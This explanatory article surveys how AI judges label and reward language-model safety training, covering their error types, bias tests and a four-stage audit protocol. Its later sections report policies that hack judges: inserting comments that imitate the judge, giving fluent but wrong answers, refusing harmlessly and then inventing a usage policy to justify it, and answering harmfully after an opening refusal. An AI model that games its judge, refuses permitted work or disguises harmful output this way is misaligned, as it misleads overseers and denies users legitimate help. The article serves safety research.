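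The harmless rate also doesn't measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, so a policy that refused everything would score 100%. The result is good evidence that AI labels can train a safer policy than one particular set of human labels did. It doesn't show that the safer policy was also more useful, or that the judge would outperform specialists on severe cases. Lee and colleagues say that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

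No one had to read this dataset for the judge to label it, but Anthropic's crowdworkers had already read and labelled it. The raters at the end also had to read harmful responses, including those from a starting model that was harmless only 64% of the time.

### Scoring responses during training

A reward model learns from responses that the policy wrote before training. As training changes the policy, its responses look less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". Developers can retrain it from time to time, but this is slow.

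Direct RLAIF leaves out the reward model. Each time the policy writes a response, the judge gives it a score from 1 to 10, and that score becomes the reward. As with pairs, the developer reads the judge's probabilities instead of taking only its top answer. The score is

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

If the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 7, 0.5 to 8 and 0.3 to 9, the weighted average is 1.4 + 4.0 + 2.7 = 8.1. The researchers then rescale it to between −1 and 1.

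On summaries, people preferred the policy trained with direct RLAIF to one trained through a reward model 60% of the time, with the same small judge used for both. On helpfulness, where the judge was identical to the starting policy, people preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. Lee and colleagues did not test direct RLAIF on harmlessness, so these results offer little evidence about how it would handle dangerous requests.

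The choice between stored labels and direct scoring also affects how large a judge a developer can afford. With stored labels, the judge evaluates each pair only once or twice, so even a very large model may be worth the price. With direct scoring, the judge has to run on every response throughout training, and Lee and colleagues used their smallest model to save computing power. A developer can have a specialist check a sample of stored labels before training the policy on them. Direct scoring removes that chance because the responses don't exist until training is under way. Since no person has to read those responses, nobody is likely to notice a wrong score before it affects the policy.

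### Rule Based Rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI tried to have a judge apply a detailed written policy instead. Human annotators had also filled gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. When ranking answers about self-harm, some favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries.

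The judge checks each response against short true-or-false statements drawn from the policy, such as that the response contains a short apology, says the model cannot comply, or criticises the user. The judge answers yes or no to each statement, and its probability of "yes" serves as a score between 0 and 1.

Whether a statement counts for or against a response depends on the request. A refusal is right when someone asks for malware but wrong when someone asks for a summary of a historical event. For requests about self-harm, the policy calls for a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's distress.

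The reward adds these numbers, each multiplied by a weight, to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where φ is the judge's probability for a statement and w is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses to each prompt: an ideal one, two flawed ones and one with the forbidden content. They therefore knew the correct order in advance. The fitting process looks at each pair and applies a penalty of

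max(0, 1 + reward of the worse response − reward of the better response),

which disappears once the better response leads by at least 1. There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Suppose a user asks for malware, and the helpfulness model scores a working answer 2.0 and a refusal 0.5. The penalty is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. Suppose we then add two statements, with invented weights of +1.5 for "refuses" and −3 for "contains forbidden content".

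- For the refusal, the judge gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, and the total is 0.5 + 1.43 − 0.06 = 1.87.
- For the working answer, it gives 0.05 and 0.90, and the total is 2.0 + 0.08 − 2.70 = −0.62.

The refusal now leads by about 2.5, so the penalty is zero.

The judge was a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because this made it more precise at labelling forbidden content. In the main results, it was the same size as the model being trained. Researchers who knew the written policy well then compared three finished models without knowing which was which.

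| Safety training | Responses free of forbidden content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into one score, which is 97.1 for the model trained with rules and 91.7 for the one trained on human labels. The score weights the columns equally, which a developer worried about severe harm would not do. The test also included only 70 prompts that called for a firm refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from public chat logs, three automatic checks found forbidden content in 4% to 5% of responses from the model trained with rules, and in about 1% or less of those from the model trained on human labels. The model trained on human labels was therefore safer, although it refused more harmless requests.

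The first model trained on the annotators' labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The researchers traced this to the choice of examples, so the annotators' judgment may not be to blame. Only a third of the harmless requests came with a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so the reward model was trained on few examples where refusing was wrong. The researchers added more such examples and used the repaired version as their baseline. A judge that scores responses during training avoids this problem because it can penalise a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one.

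The rules required much less human reading than the human labels did. For the labels, annotators sampled four responses to each of several thousand prompts and rated them from 1 to 7. Their instructions asked for a wide spread of ratings, which gave them a reason to seek out bad responses. For the rules, researchers labelled 518 responses and used them to refine the judge's questions.

Mu and colleagues say the method suits behaviour that people can describe in explicit, easily judged rules. An apology is easy to spot, but whether a chemical procedure would work is much harder to judge. Dividing that question into smaller ones does not give the judge knowledge it lacks.

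### People and a judge labelling together

For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues had human annotators label responses with help from GPT-4. In their earlier work, labels made by people alone had been inconsistent, even after the annotators were trained extensively. For each question and response, GPT-4 first suggested a label and explained its reasoning. One of 28 full-time annotators then read the response and the analysis and decided on the final label. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 19 categories, from privacy violations to animal abuse. GPT-4 was probably much more capable than the models that wrote the responses, which had only about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

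GPT-4 also inspected the finished work, because the human inspectors could not keep up. In a batch of 1,000 labels, it would check 200. If fewer than 160 passed, the annotators would redo the whole batch. A human team would then check 100 and require at least 85 to be right. Finally, researchers would check another 50 to 100 against a similar standard.

These checks are less independent than they look. Suppose GPT-4 labels a harmful response as safe, and a tired annotator accepts the label. If GPT-4 then inspects that label, it will probably repeat the error. Only the human inspectors are likely to catch the mistake, and they check a small part of the batch. Ji and colleagues report how often human inspectors agreed with GPT-4, but agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct when the annotators have already seen GPT-4's answer.

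The design does little to reduce exposure, because an annotator still handles every response. GPT-4's analysis may shorten the time spent on each one. But Ji and colleagues found that most models tend to refuse when given sensitive material, and concluded that human quality control remained essential. If refusals are most common on the worst material, annotators get the least help with it.

A carefully checked label can also be wrong under a different definition of safety. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for applying new safety policies without retraining, describes relabelling *PKU-SafeRLHF* examples under a stricter policy. Most of the labels that changed were for responses that stated relevant facts in a neutral tone. Many of these were acceptable under the original guidelines but unsafe under the new policy if they could help someone cause harm. A developer who reuses the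 dataset also adopts the original guidelines' treatment of such cases.

### Laboratory practice in 2025 and 2026

These designs date from 2022 to 2024. OpenAI's more recent papers describe judges that apply a written policy and assess how dangerous a response is, instead of only choosing between two responses.

OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models with a method called deliberative alignment. A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, receives a prompt and the safety policy for that type of request, and consults the policy to answer. A judge with access to the same policy discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

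In this step, the judge filters the answers that the policy is trained to imitate. A stronger model can also write the answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines this approach, with a stronger reasoning model teaching a weaker one and a reward model filtering the examples. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers, but any teacher mistake that passes the filter enters the training data.

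For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the filter and changed the reward. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier training had taught models to look for bad intent in the prompt. They asked o3, in two wordings, for the current, wiring and battery needed to set off a firework compound from a distance. o3 gave full details when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording was blunter.

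The new method, safe-completion training, rewards the model being trained according to what its response contains. One reward model scores the response's safety and another its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A refusal can earn a good helpfulness score if it explains itself and offers a safe alternative. The invented scores below are for responses to a user who asks how car thieves operate, a question OpenAI's policy allows the model to answer only in general terms.

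| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| General overview of well-known methods | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overview with some usable detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Complete working instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Rule Based Rewards adds the safety and helpfulness scores, so a very helpful response can make up for a safety penalty if the weights are badly set. Multiplying the scores prevents this when the safety score is zero, because the reward is then zero too. But multiplying also makes it more important to get the safety score right. If the safety model wrongly gave the complete instructions 1.0, they would earn the highest reward in the table.

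The scoring is also harder than before. The main question under the new policy is whether the response would make the harmful act materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting, rather than whether the user was asking for help with wrongdoing, as it was under the older policy. A reader can recognise a refusal without knowing any chemistry, but may need to know a lot of it to tell a general overview from a useful one.

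Yuan and colleagues tested the new method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared o3 with GPT-5, then trained and compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Of the smaller models, the one trained with the new method gave safer responses when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe responses when it was plainly malicious. In both comparisons, the new method made responses more helpful and the remaining failures less severe.

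A reasoning model graded these responses for safety and helpfulness. If it shares a blind spot with the models that supplied the rewards, it will miss the same errors. OpenAI also used human reviewers, which makes the result more convincing, though its reliability still depends on whether those reviewers could recognise dangerous detail in specialised fields.

The table compares the designs by what the judge does and what people still read.

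| Design | Judge | What the judge provides | What people still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Same series as the policy | Choice between two responses | Provocative prompts and test conversations |
| RLAIF | PaLM 2 Large, for an Extra-Small policy | Choice between two responses | Responses from finished models |
| Direct RLAIF | Same size as the policy | Score from 1 to 10 during training | Responses from finished models (not tried on harmful requests) |
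| Rule Based Rewards | Same size as the policy in the main results | Yes-or-no answers, combined into a reward | 518 responses for tuning, plus test responses |
| *PKU-SafeRLHF* | GPT-4, for much smaller models | Suggested label, and a first inspection | Every response |
| Safe-completions | Reasoning model as filter, reward models for scoring | Filtered examples, then a safety score during training | Responses in human review |

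Anthropic also still uses crowdworkers. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that they help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The company requires the platforms that employ them to follow its standards for worker wellness. It also says it trains its models towards the values in a written constitution.

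Nearly four years after introducing Constitutional AI, Anthropic still pays people to choose between responses and to provoke its models. In its description of crowdworkers, Anthropic doesn't give figures for this work or say how distressing the material is. AI judges may now handle most of the worst text while people compare ordinary answers, but the description is also consistent with workers still reading a great deal of that text.

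## How the judge's ability limits the trained model

A policy trained on a judge's labels learns what to avoid largely from those labels, so it can also learn the judge's mistakes. The quality ceiling is the limit these mistakes place on how safe the policy can become.

A model trained on a judge's labels can be more accurate than the judge, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of labels. If a judge picks the safer response in 80% of pairs, the model trained on its labels may prefer the safer response more than 80% of the time. But where the judge usually prefers the more harmful response to a certain kind of request, the model tends to learn that preference too, and more labels from the same judge only reinforce the error.

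### Why a judge gets a comparison wrong

A judge may not know enough to compare two responses. If both describe a way to contaminate a water supply and only one method would work, a judge that doesn't understand the chemistry may prefer the response with the working method because it sounds more cautious.

A judge can also miss harm that it has the knowledge to recognize. It might catch a dangerous instruction stated in one plain sentence but miss the same instruction when it is embedded in computer code, written in slang or an uncommon language, or spread over 40 messages that each look harmless.

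Sometimes the judge fully understands the response but applies a different standard of harm from the developer's. Suppose a user asks how cults recruit new members. A company that sells research tools may want its model to answer fully, while one that makes a homework app for young children may not. A judge that applied the research company's standard would mislabel many responses for the homework company.

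More capable models generally know more and overlook less, so a stronger judge should make fewer errors from ignorance or inattention. It will not necessarily be better at applying the definition of safety it is given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave judges two altered definitions of safety and compared their verdicts with labels adjusted to match. Most of the judges could not adapt, and their accuracy dropped sharply.

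The judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) responded when the written rules became stricter or more lenient, but some also changed their verdicts when the researchers reworded the rules without changing the meaning. Of the four judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under one set of rules and the most sensitive under another. A developer therefore has to test a judge on the rules the judge will apply.

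### Random and consistent mistakes

Suppose that a careful panel would call response A safer than response B with probability p, and that the judge reverses the panel's choice with probability e, whatever the pair contains. The judge's label favours A if the panel would choose A and the judge doesn't reverse it, or if the panel would choose B and the judge does. The probability of a label for A is therefore

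q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

If e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so q is above one half exactly when p is, and the safer response still gets most of the labels. For example, when p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, q is 0.74. The gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but the safer response still scores higher.

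A reward model with enough of these labels can rank nearly every pair correctly, even though one label in five is wrong. But when two responses are close in safety, detecting the difference takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would without errors, where e is the error rate. That is 2.8 times as many for e = 0.2 and 25 times as many for e = 0.4. The smaller gaps between reward scores also weaken the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the policy may change less.

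Consistent mistakes don't cancel out. Two judges could each label 100,000 pairs of responses and get 80% of them right. One makes its mistakes at random. The other is right about everything except drug requests written in street slang, which make up 20% of the pairs. On those it always prefers the more harmful response.

| | Random mistakes | Always wrong on slang |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, 20,000 slang pairs | 80% | 0% |
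| Correct labels, 80,000 other pairs | 80% | 100% |
| Correct labels, all pairs | 80% | 80% |
| Pairs that a well-trained reward model ranks correctly | Nearly 100% | 80% |

The judge that is always wrong on slang trains the reward model to score harmful answers higher whenever a user writes in slang, and the policy learns to produce those answers. With this judge, the trained model cannot do better than 80%.

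A developer who checked 200 random pairs against human labels would find about 40 mistakes by either judge, and could tell the judges apart only by sorting the mistakes by subject. Mistakes in rare categories are even harder to detect. If the slang requests made up one pair in 1,000, a judge that was wrong only on those would be 99.9% accurate and could still train the policy to answer all of them harmfully.

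Real judges make both kinds of mistake, and their error rate varies by kind of pair. With plenty of data, a reward model follows the judge's majority verdict on each kind of pair the model can distinguish from the others. It learns the correct preference where the judge errs less than half the time and the wrong one where the judge errs more often.

The reward model's own ability also matters, because a model that cannot learn the pattern behind its teacher's mistakes can sometimes avoid them. If the reward model could not distinguish slang from other requests, it would learn one rule from all 100,000 labels. Since 80% of those labels are right, it would probably rank the slang pairs correctly too.

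### Models that outperform their teachers

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a strong model could learn from a much weaker one. The weak model stood in for people who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, often wrongly. They then trained a large model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

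(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

A model can become more accurate than the labels it is trained on. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. It typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also reinforced its own confident predictions.

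The method worked much less well at predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, the task closest to safety labelling. Burns and colleagues point out that a weak model's mistakes depend on the content of each example, which makes them harder to overcome than random noise. They also suspect that their experiments were easier than the real problem. The large model had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, so the weak labels may have needed only to indicate what the task was.

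The same reasoning suggests that a weak safety judge might be good enough when the model being trained already knows the subject. A large model has probably read enough about burglary to recognise useful advice for burglars, even if many of the labels it is trained on are wrong. It has much less to draw on when judging whether a new laboratory method would work, or whether a particular company allows answers about cults.

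Later work tries to explain when the student surpasses the teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theory by Lang and colleagues in which this happens when the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes, as with the reward model that could not recognise slang. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues mathematically that the student's earlier general training is essential, because without it the noise in the labels overwhelms what it could learn. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses finding out whether the strong model can already answer the question correctly.

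*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looks instead at differences in what the models have learned. A student that is 60% accurate might reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is 70% accurate, because each gets some questions right that the other gets wrong. A judge trained on much the same data as the policy would therefore be less useful, even if it were larger.

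### What a larger judge adds

A judge's average agreement with people can be a poor predictor of how good the finished policy will be. Lee and colleagues at Google used their largest and smallest PaLM 2 judges to train separate summarization policies, both of the smallest model size. The largest judge agreed with people about 15 percentage points more often than the smallest. People preferred the policy trained with the largest judge to the starting model 71% of the time, and the policy trained with the smallest judge 68% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and both figures were 59% after adjustment for summary length.

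Random mistakes may explain why losing 15 points of agreement had so little effect. The smallest judge had a strong position bias, but averaging its judgments over the two orders reduces that bias. The reward model trained on its labels matched 66.4% of human choices, slightly more than the judge's own 62.7%. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, so this is only a hint that the mistakes cancelled out.

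In another experiment, a much smaller difference in agreement seemed to matter more. Lee and colleagues gave the large judge two different prompts, which produced labels that agreed with people 76.1% and 78.0% of the time. People preferred the policy trained on the better labels in 59% of direct comparisons, or 55% after adjusting for length. Each experiment compared only two policies, but together they suggest that the kind of mistake matters at least as much as the number of mistakes. Neither experiment tested safety, and judging a summary of a Reddit post requires little specialist knowledge.

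Mu and colleagues varied the size of their yes-or-no safety judge and tested each size on the examples they had labelled by hand.

| Size of judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% |
| Small | 68.1% |
| Medium | 74.8% |
| Large | 93.6% |

They then used judges of each size to train a medium-sized policy. The policy's safety was about the same with every judge, even though the smallest judge did worse than chance. With larger judges, the policy became more willing to answer harmless requests. According to the researchers, the small judges mainly encouraged refusals.

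The policy had also learned from examples of ideal answers before the judge scored anything, which may have kept it safe whichever judge the researchers used. A developer who measured only harmful responses could have concluded that the judge's size made no difference, but the policy trained with the smallest judge would have refused many of its users' reasonable questions.

A stronger model can also help by providing answers for the policy to imitate, without judging anything. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes work in which training a policy on a stronger model's answers could outperform the full RLAIF procedure. Some of the improvement that developers credit to AI feedback may therefore come from access to a better model. If such a model exists, it may be more useful for writing safe answers than for ranking the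 policy's attempts.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Calculations that treat the judge's mistakes as random assume a fixed set of responses. During reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new ones, and training makes those that score well more likely. If the judge wrongly gives a high reward to a type of response that appears once in 1,000 at the start, that type can become common.

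This is easy to see in mathematics because the right answer is known. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems and rewarded them when a judge accepted their solutions. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer. With the weakest judge from the Qwen family, the smaller model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 9% over 150 training steps, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to almost all. Many of the accepted solutions were fluent and mostly correct. In one, the model set out the sum 5 + 8 + 28 correctly but gave the answer as 31 instead of 41.

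Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less often. Larger judges also did better within each family of models, but size was a poor predictor of performance across families. Three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller policy's wrong answers.

A judge's absolute accuracy seemed to matter more than its lead over the policy. A 3-billion-parameter judge about six times the size of its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a 7-billion-parameter judge about five times the size of its policy. Wang tested only 12 combinations of judge and policy, too few to separate the effects of accuracy and lead. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a mediocre judge merely because it is stronger than the policy.

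A judge that scores well on a fixed test can still train a poor policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which judges were trained to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which then graded the policies trained with them. Some judges reasoned before giving a score and others gave it immediately. Both kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree, but they produced very different policies. With the immediate judges, the reward kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's grades began to fall. A policy trained with a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters did far better than one trained with an immediate judge of 14 billion.

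The models trained with reasoning judges scored well partly because they learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and add a note saying that the refusal was appropriate. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 rated these responses highly, and GPT-4.1 chose one such model over Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on creative writing. The experiment tested general quality, but this behaviour is especially worrying for safety training, because a harmless rate doesn't penalise needless refusals.

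*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety. It used a commercial judge called Jev to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Jev returns the probability that a response is harmful, and the reward was one minus that probability. On HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, the share of requests that the Llama model carried out fell from 28.7% to 4.0% in one run and to 15.3% in another.

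The researchers also tracked confident misses, which are harmful responses that a judge rates as safe with high confidence. Another model, Qwen3Guard, labeled which responses were harmful. In the main Llama run, confident misses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. But in most runs, they made up a growing share of the remaining harmful responses. In a hypothetical example, if harmful responses fall from 100 to 20 in every 1,000 and confident misses fall from 10 to 6, the share of harmful responses that the judge confidently misses rises from 10% to 30%.

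A small change in the reward reversed part of this improvement, even though the judge was the same. When Lee, Moon and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any response that Jev rated less than 50% likely to be harmful and 0 to the rest, confident misses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. The original reward scores a refusal rated 1% likely to be harmful slightly higher than a harmful answer rated 6% likely. Both score 1 with the simplified reward, so training no longer favors the refusal. Results on HarmBench still improved, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

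These figures probably overstate how much harm got through. When people checked a sample of responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, they judged only 13.3% harmful. The direction of change is more informative than the exact percentages, but it still depends mainly on another model's verdicts.

When a different model, WildGuard, was the judge, confident misses rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of two runs, as measured by a second checking model. Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. To catch these, the judge needed to give enough weight to the text after the refusal, which required little extra knowledge.

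### When no stronger judge exists

A developer training its most capable model has no stronger model to use as a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suggest that the previous generation of model could be a natural choice to judge the next. They tested a version of this at Google DeepMind, with a smaller Gemini model judging a more capable one on difficult maths problems.

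The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, and the policy's accuracy started slightly below that. Trained on the judge's verdicts, the policy reached 72.6%, surpassing the judge. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. A policy trained on the correct answers instead reached 77.3%.

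The researchers could see the peak because they had the correct answers. A developer training on harmful content usually doesn't have them, and so would not know when to stop training.

Debate is one proposed remedy. Kenton and colleagues had the policy also play a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. The critic had to be limited to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Showing the judge two solutions to compare, as developers do for safety preferences, led the policy to exploit the judge sooner than having the judge score one solution at a time.

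Debate may raise the limit set by the judge's ability without removing it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of four oversight games in which every method's success rate fell as the supervised system became stronger, although debate did best.

Debate may also suit mathematics better than harm, because a judge can check a disputed line of algebra but can't run a disputed laboratory procedure. A critic that explains exactly why a response is dangerous may have to say which steps would work, which adds to the dangerous text the developer has to protect. If the dispute is over the standard of harm, the more persuasive side may win even if its standard is no closer to what the developer wants.

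Some evidence suggests that a model can judge the safety of larger ones. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model judged two healthcare assistants with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Over five rounds of training, the assistants developed much as they did with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The results also showed that such judges are not reliable for every model. The similar results from the two judges show that the cheaper one can replace the other, but both could still make the same mistake, such as misjudging a dangerous dose.

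At the frontier, a judge can still benefit from written rules and a finished response to examine, as in Constitutional AI. It can also reason for longer, which Liu and colleagues found produced better policies, at least when gpt-oss-120b evaluated them. Longer reasoning should help a judge notice harm, and clear rules should help it apply the right standard, but neither supplies missing scientific knowledge. If the new model has more virology knowledge than the older model judging it, the judge may mistake a working method for a vague overview and pass it. A specialist who is allowed to read the response would have to catch that mistake.

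## Errors that capable judges make on harmful content

A judge with enough knowledge to compare two responses can still label the more harmful one as safer. It may rate a response by its wording instead of its content, or confidently make a mistake that other models would also make. Some judges also refuse to compare harmful material.

### Apologies, order and other surface cues

Language models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologies and safe responses tend to go together. A judge that relies on this pattern will overrate the safety of a response that apologises and then gives the harmful answer.

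*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges from five model families for this and similar weaknesses, using 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and the rest covered sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Trained annotators had already chosen the safer response in each pair, with outside specialists handling the CSAM.

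The researchers then changed responses in ways that should not affect their safety. They added an opening apology, a made-up source, or a closing offer of more help, or had a model reword the response to make it longer. They also reversed the order of the two responses.

In the tie test, the judge compares a response with an altered copy of itself, and the right answer is that they are equally safe. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge prefers the altered copy minus the percentage in which it prefers the original. If a judge chose the copy with the apology 70% of the time, chose the original 10% of the time and called the rest ties, it would score +60.

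The win-rate test is closer to how developers use judges. The judge compares responses from two models, then compares them again after researchers make the same change to every response from one model. The result is the shift in that model's win rate, which would be zero if the judge ignored the change. For example, a rise from 50% to 62% is a shift of 12 percentage points.

The table gives results for eight of the judges, with the larger model of each family first. In the last column, a positive number means the judge favoured whichever response came first.

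| Judge | Agreement with people | Apology, tie test | Apology, win-rate shift | Order, win-rate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | +48 | +12 | +4 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | +46 | +4 | −16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 | −4 |
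| GPT-4o Mini | 69% | +76 | +12 | −23 |

GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with the apology almost every time. The harmful text was identical in both copies and the judge could have called a tie, although an apology arguably makes a response very slightly safer by signaling disapproval. The effect was much smaller in the win-rate test, where the responses also differed in substance. Those figures better indicate how many training labels an apology might change.

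The order of the responses had the largest effect in the win-rate test. Averaging over both orders reduces this bias but not the effect of apologies, because an apology stays with its response in either position. Made-up sources had a smaller effect, lowering a model's win rate by up to 8 points, and extra length and offers of help changed it by less than 3 points.

Larger judges were not consistently more robust. Order affected smaller models less in the Llama, Command R and Mistral families, but generally more in the Claude and GPT-4 families. Apologies shifted smaller models' verdicts more in every family except GPT-4. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that small models may inherit the association with apologies from the larger models that helped train them.

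Agreement with human annotators did not predict robustness either. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often and strongly favoured apologies, while Command R Plus agreed with them least and was barely affected by apologies. This can happen because in ordinary test sets, as in the training data, the safer response is often the one that apologises. If only the safer response apologised in 80 of 100 test pairs, a judge that always picked the apology would get those 80 right without understanding any of them. But it would fail badly when judging a policy that had learned to apologise before giving harmful answers.

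These judges date from 2023 and 2024. Newer tests have mixed results, and none repeats the experiment exactly. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues) added an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of safety to the end of 801 harmful responses. These additions changed at most 1.7% of Jev's harmful verdicts, and none of its confident ones. But a refusal at the start of a response may be more misleading. When the policy trained with WildGuard learned to refuse first and then answer, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

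The wording of a judge's instructions is another surface cue that can change its verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, moving a policy's exceptions to the front affected three of the four small judges more than any other rewording did. GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, changed no more verdicts after a rewording than when given the same prompt twice. However, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a study by Zhang in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged responses to 400 harmful requests, and the choice of judging prompt moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. The two results may be compatible, since prompts that differ in meaning should produce different verdicts.

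Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant propose asking judges narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, and having them reason before they answer. They did not test either remedy, although OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards use narrow questions of this kind. A developer can run the tie test on its own judge cheaply and without human labels, because the test is designed so that the right answer is always a tie.

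### Confident mistakes during training

Researchers can test a judge only for the weaknesses they think of, but training a policy may expose others. Reward overoptimization is training past the point where a higher reward means better responses, as happened in Wang's experiments with maths judges. Lee, Moon and colleagues cite a finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) that overoptimization follows predictable scaling laws when a second, "gold" reward model serves as the standard.

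Developers rarely have such a standard for harmful content, so the team studied where the harmful responses that remain after training end up, especially how many the judge confidently passes.

If p is Jev's probability that a response is harmful, its confidence is

c = max(p, 1 − p).

A confidence gate accepts the verdict if the confidence c reaches a threshold, which was 0.93 in this study, and otherwise sends the response to a more capable and more expensive judge. A response with p = 0.30 has a confidence of 0.70, so it goes to the second judge. A response with p = 0.04 has a confidence of 0.96, so the gate accepts it as safe without further review. A harmful response accepted this way is a confident miss.

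Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, or 11.2%. It never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the misses to 1.9% but increased the second judge's share of all responses from 19.4% to 63%, which removes much of the saving that justifies the gate.

#### Checking a judge in four stages

The researchers propose a protocol for any judge that returns probabilities:

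1. Before training, fix the judge's question and choose the lowest threshold at which its confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate. The study used 100 labelled responses for this.
2. Test the judge on other responses that people have labelled, to find out whether it tends to miss harm or to raise false alarms.
3. Train the policy and track confident misses with two other models, whose verdicts never affect the reward.
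4. Have people audit a sample of responses from the end of training.

If the vendor updates the judge, the developer repeats the second and third stages and checks whether the old threshold still works. The second stage is cheap. Running a new version of Jev on all 4,324 test responses cost $0.14 and revealed 29 confident misses, almost the same number as before.

The third stage depends on two measures. The *share* of passed harm is the proportion of harmful responses that the judge confidently passes. The *amount* is the number of confident misses as a percentage of all responses to harmful prompts. They are related by

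amount = rate of harmful responses × share.

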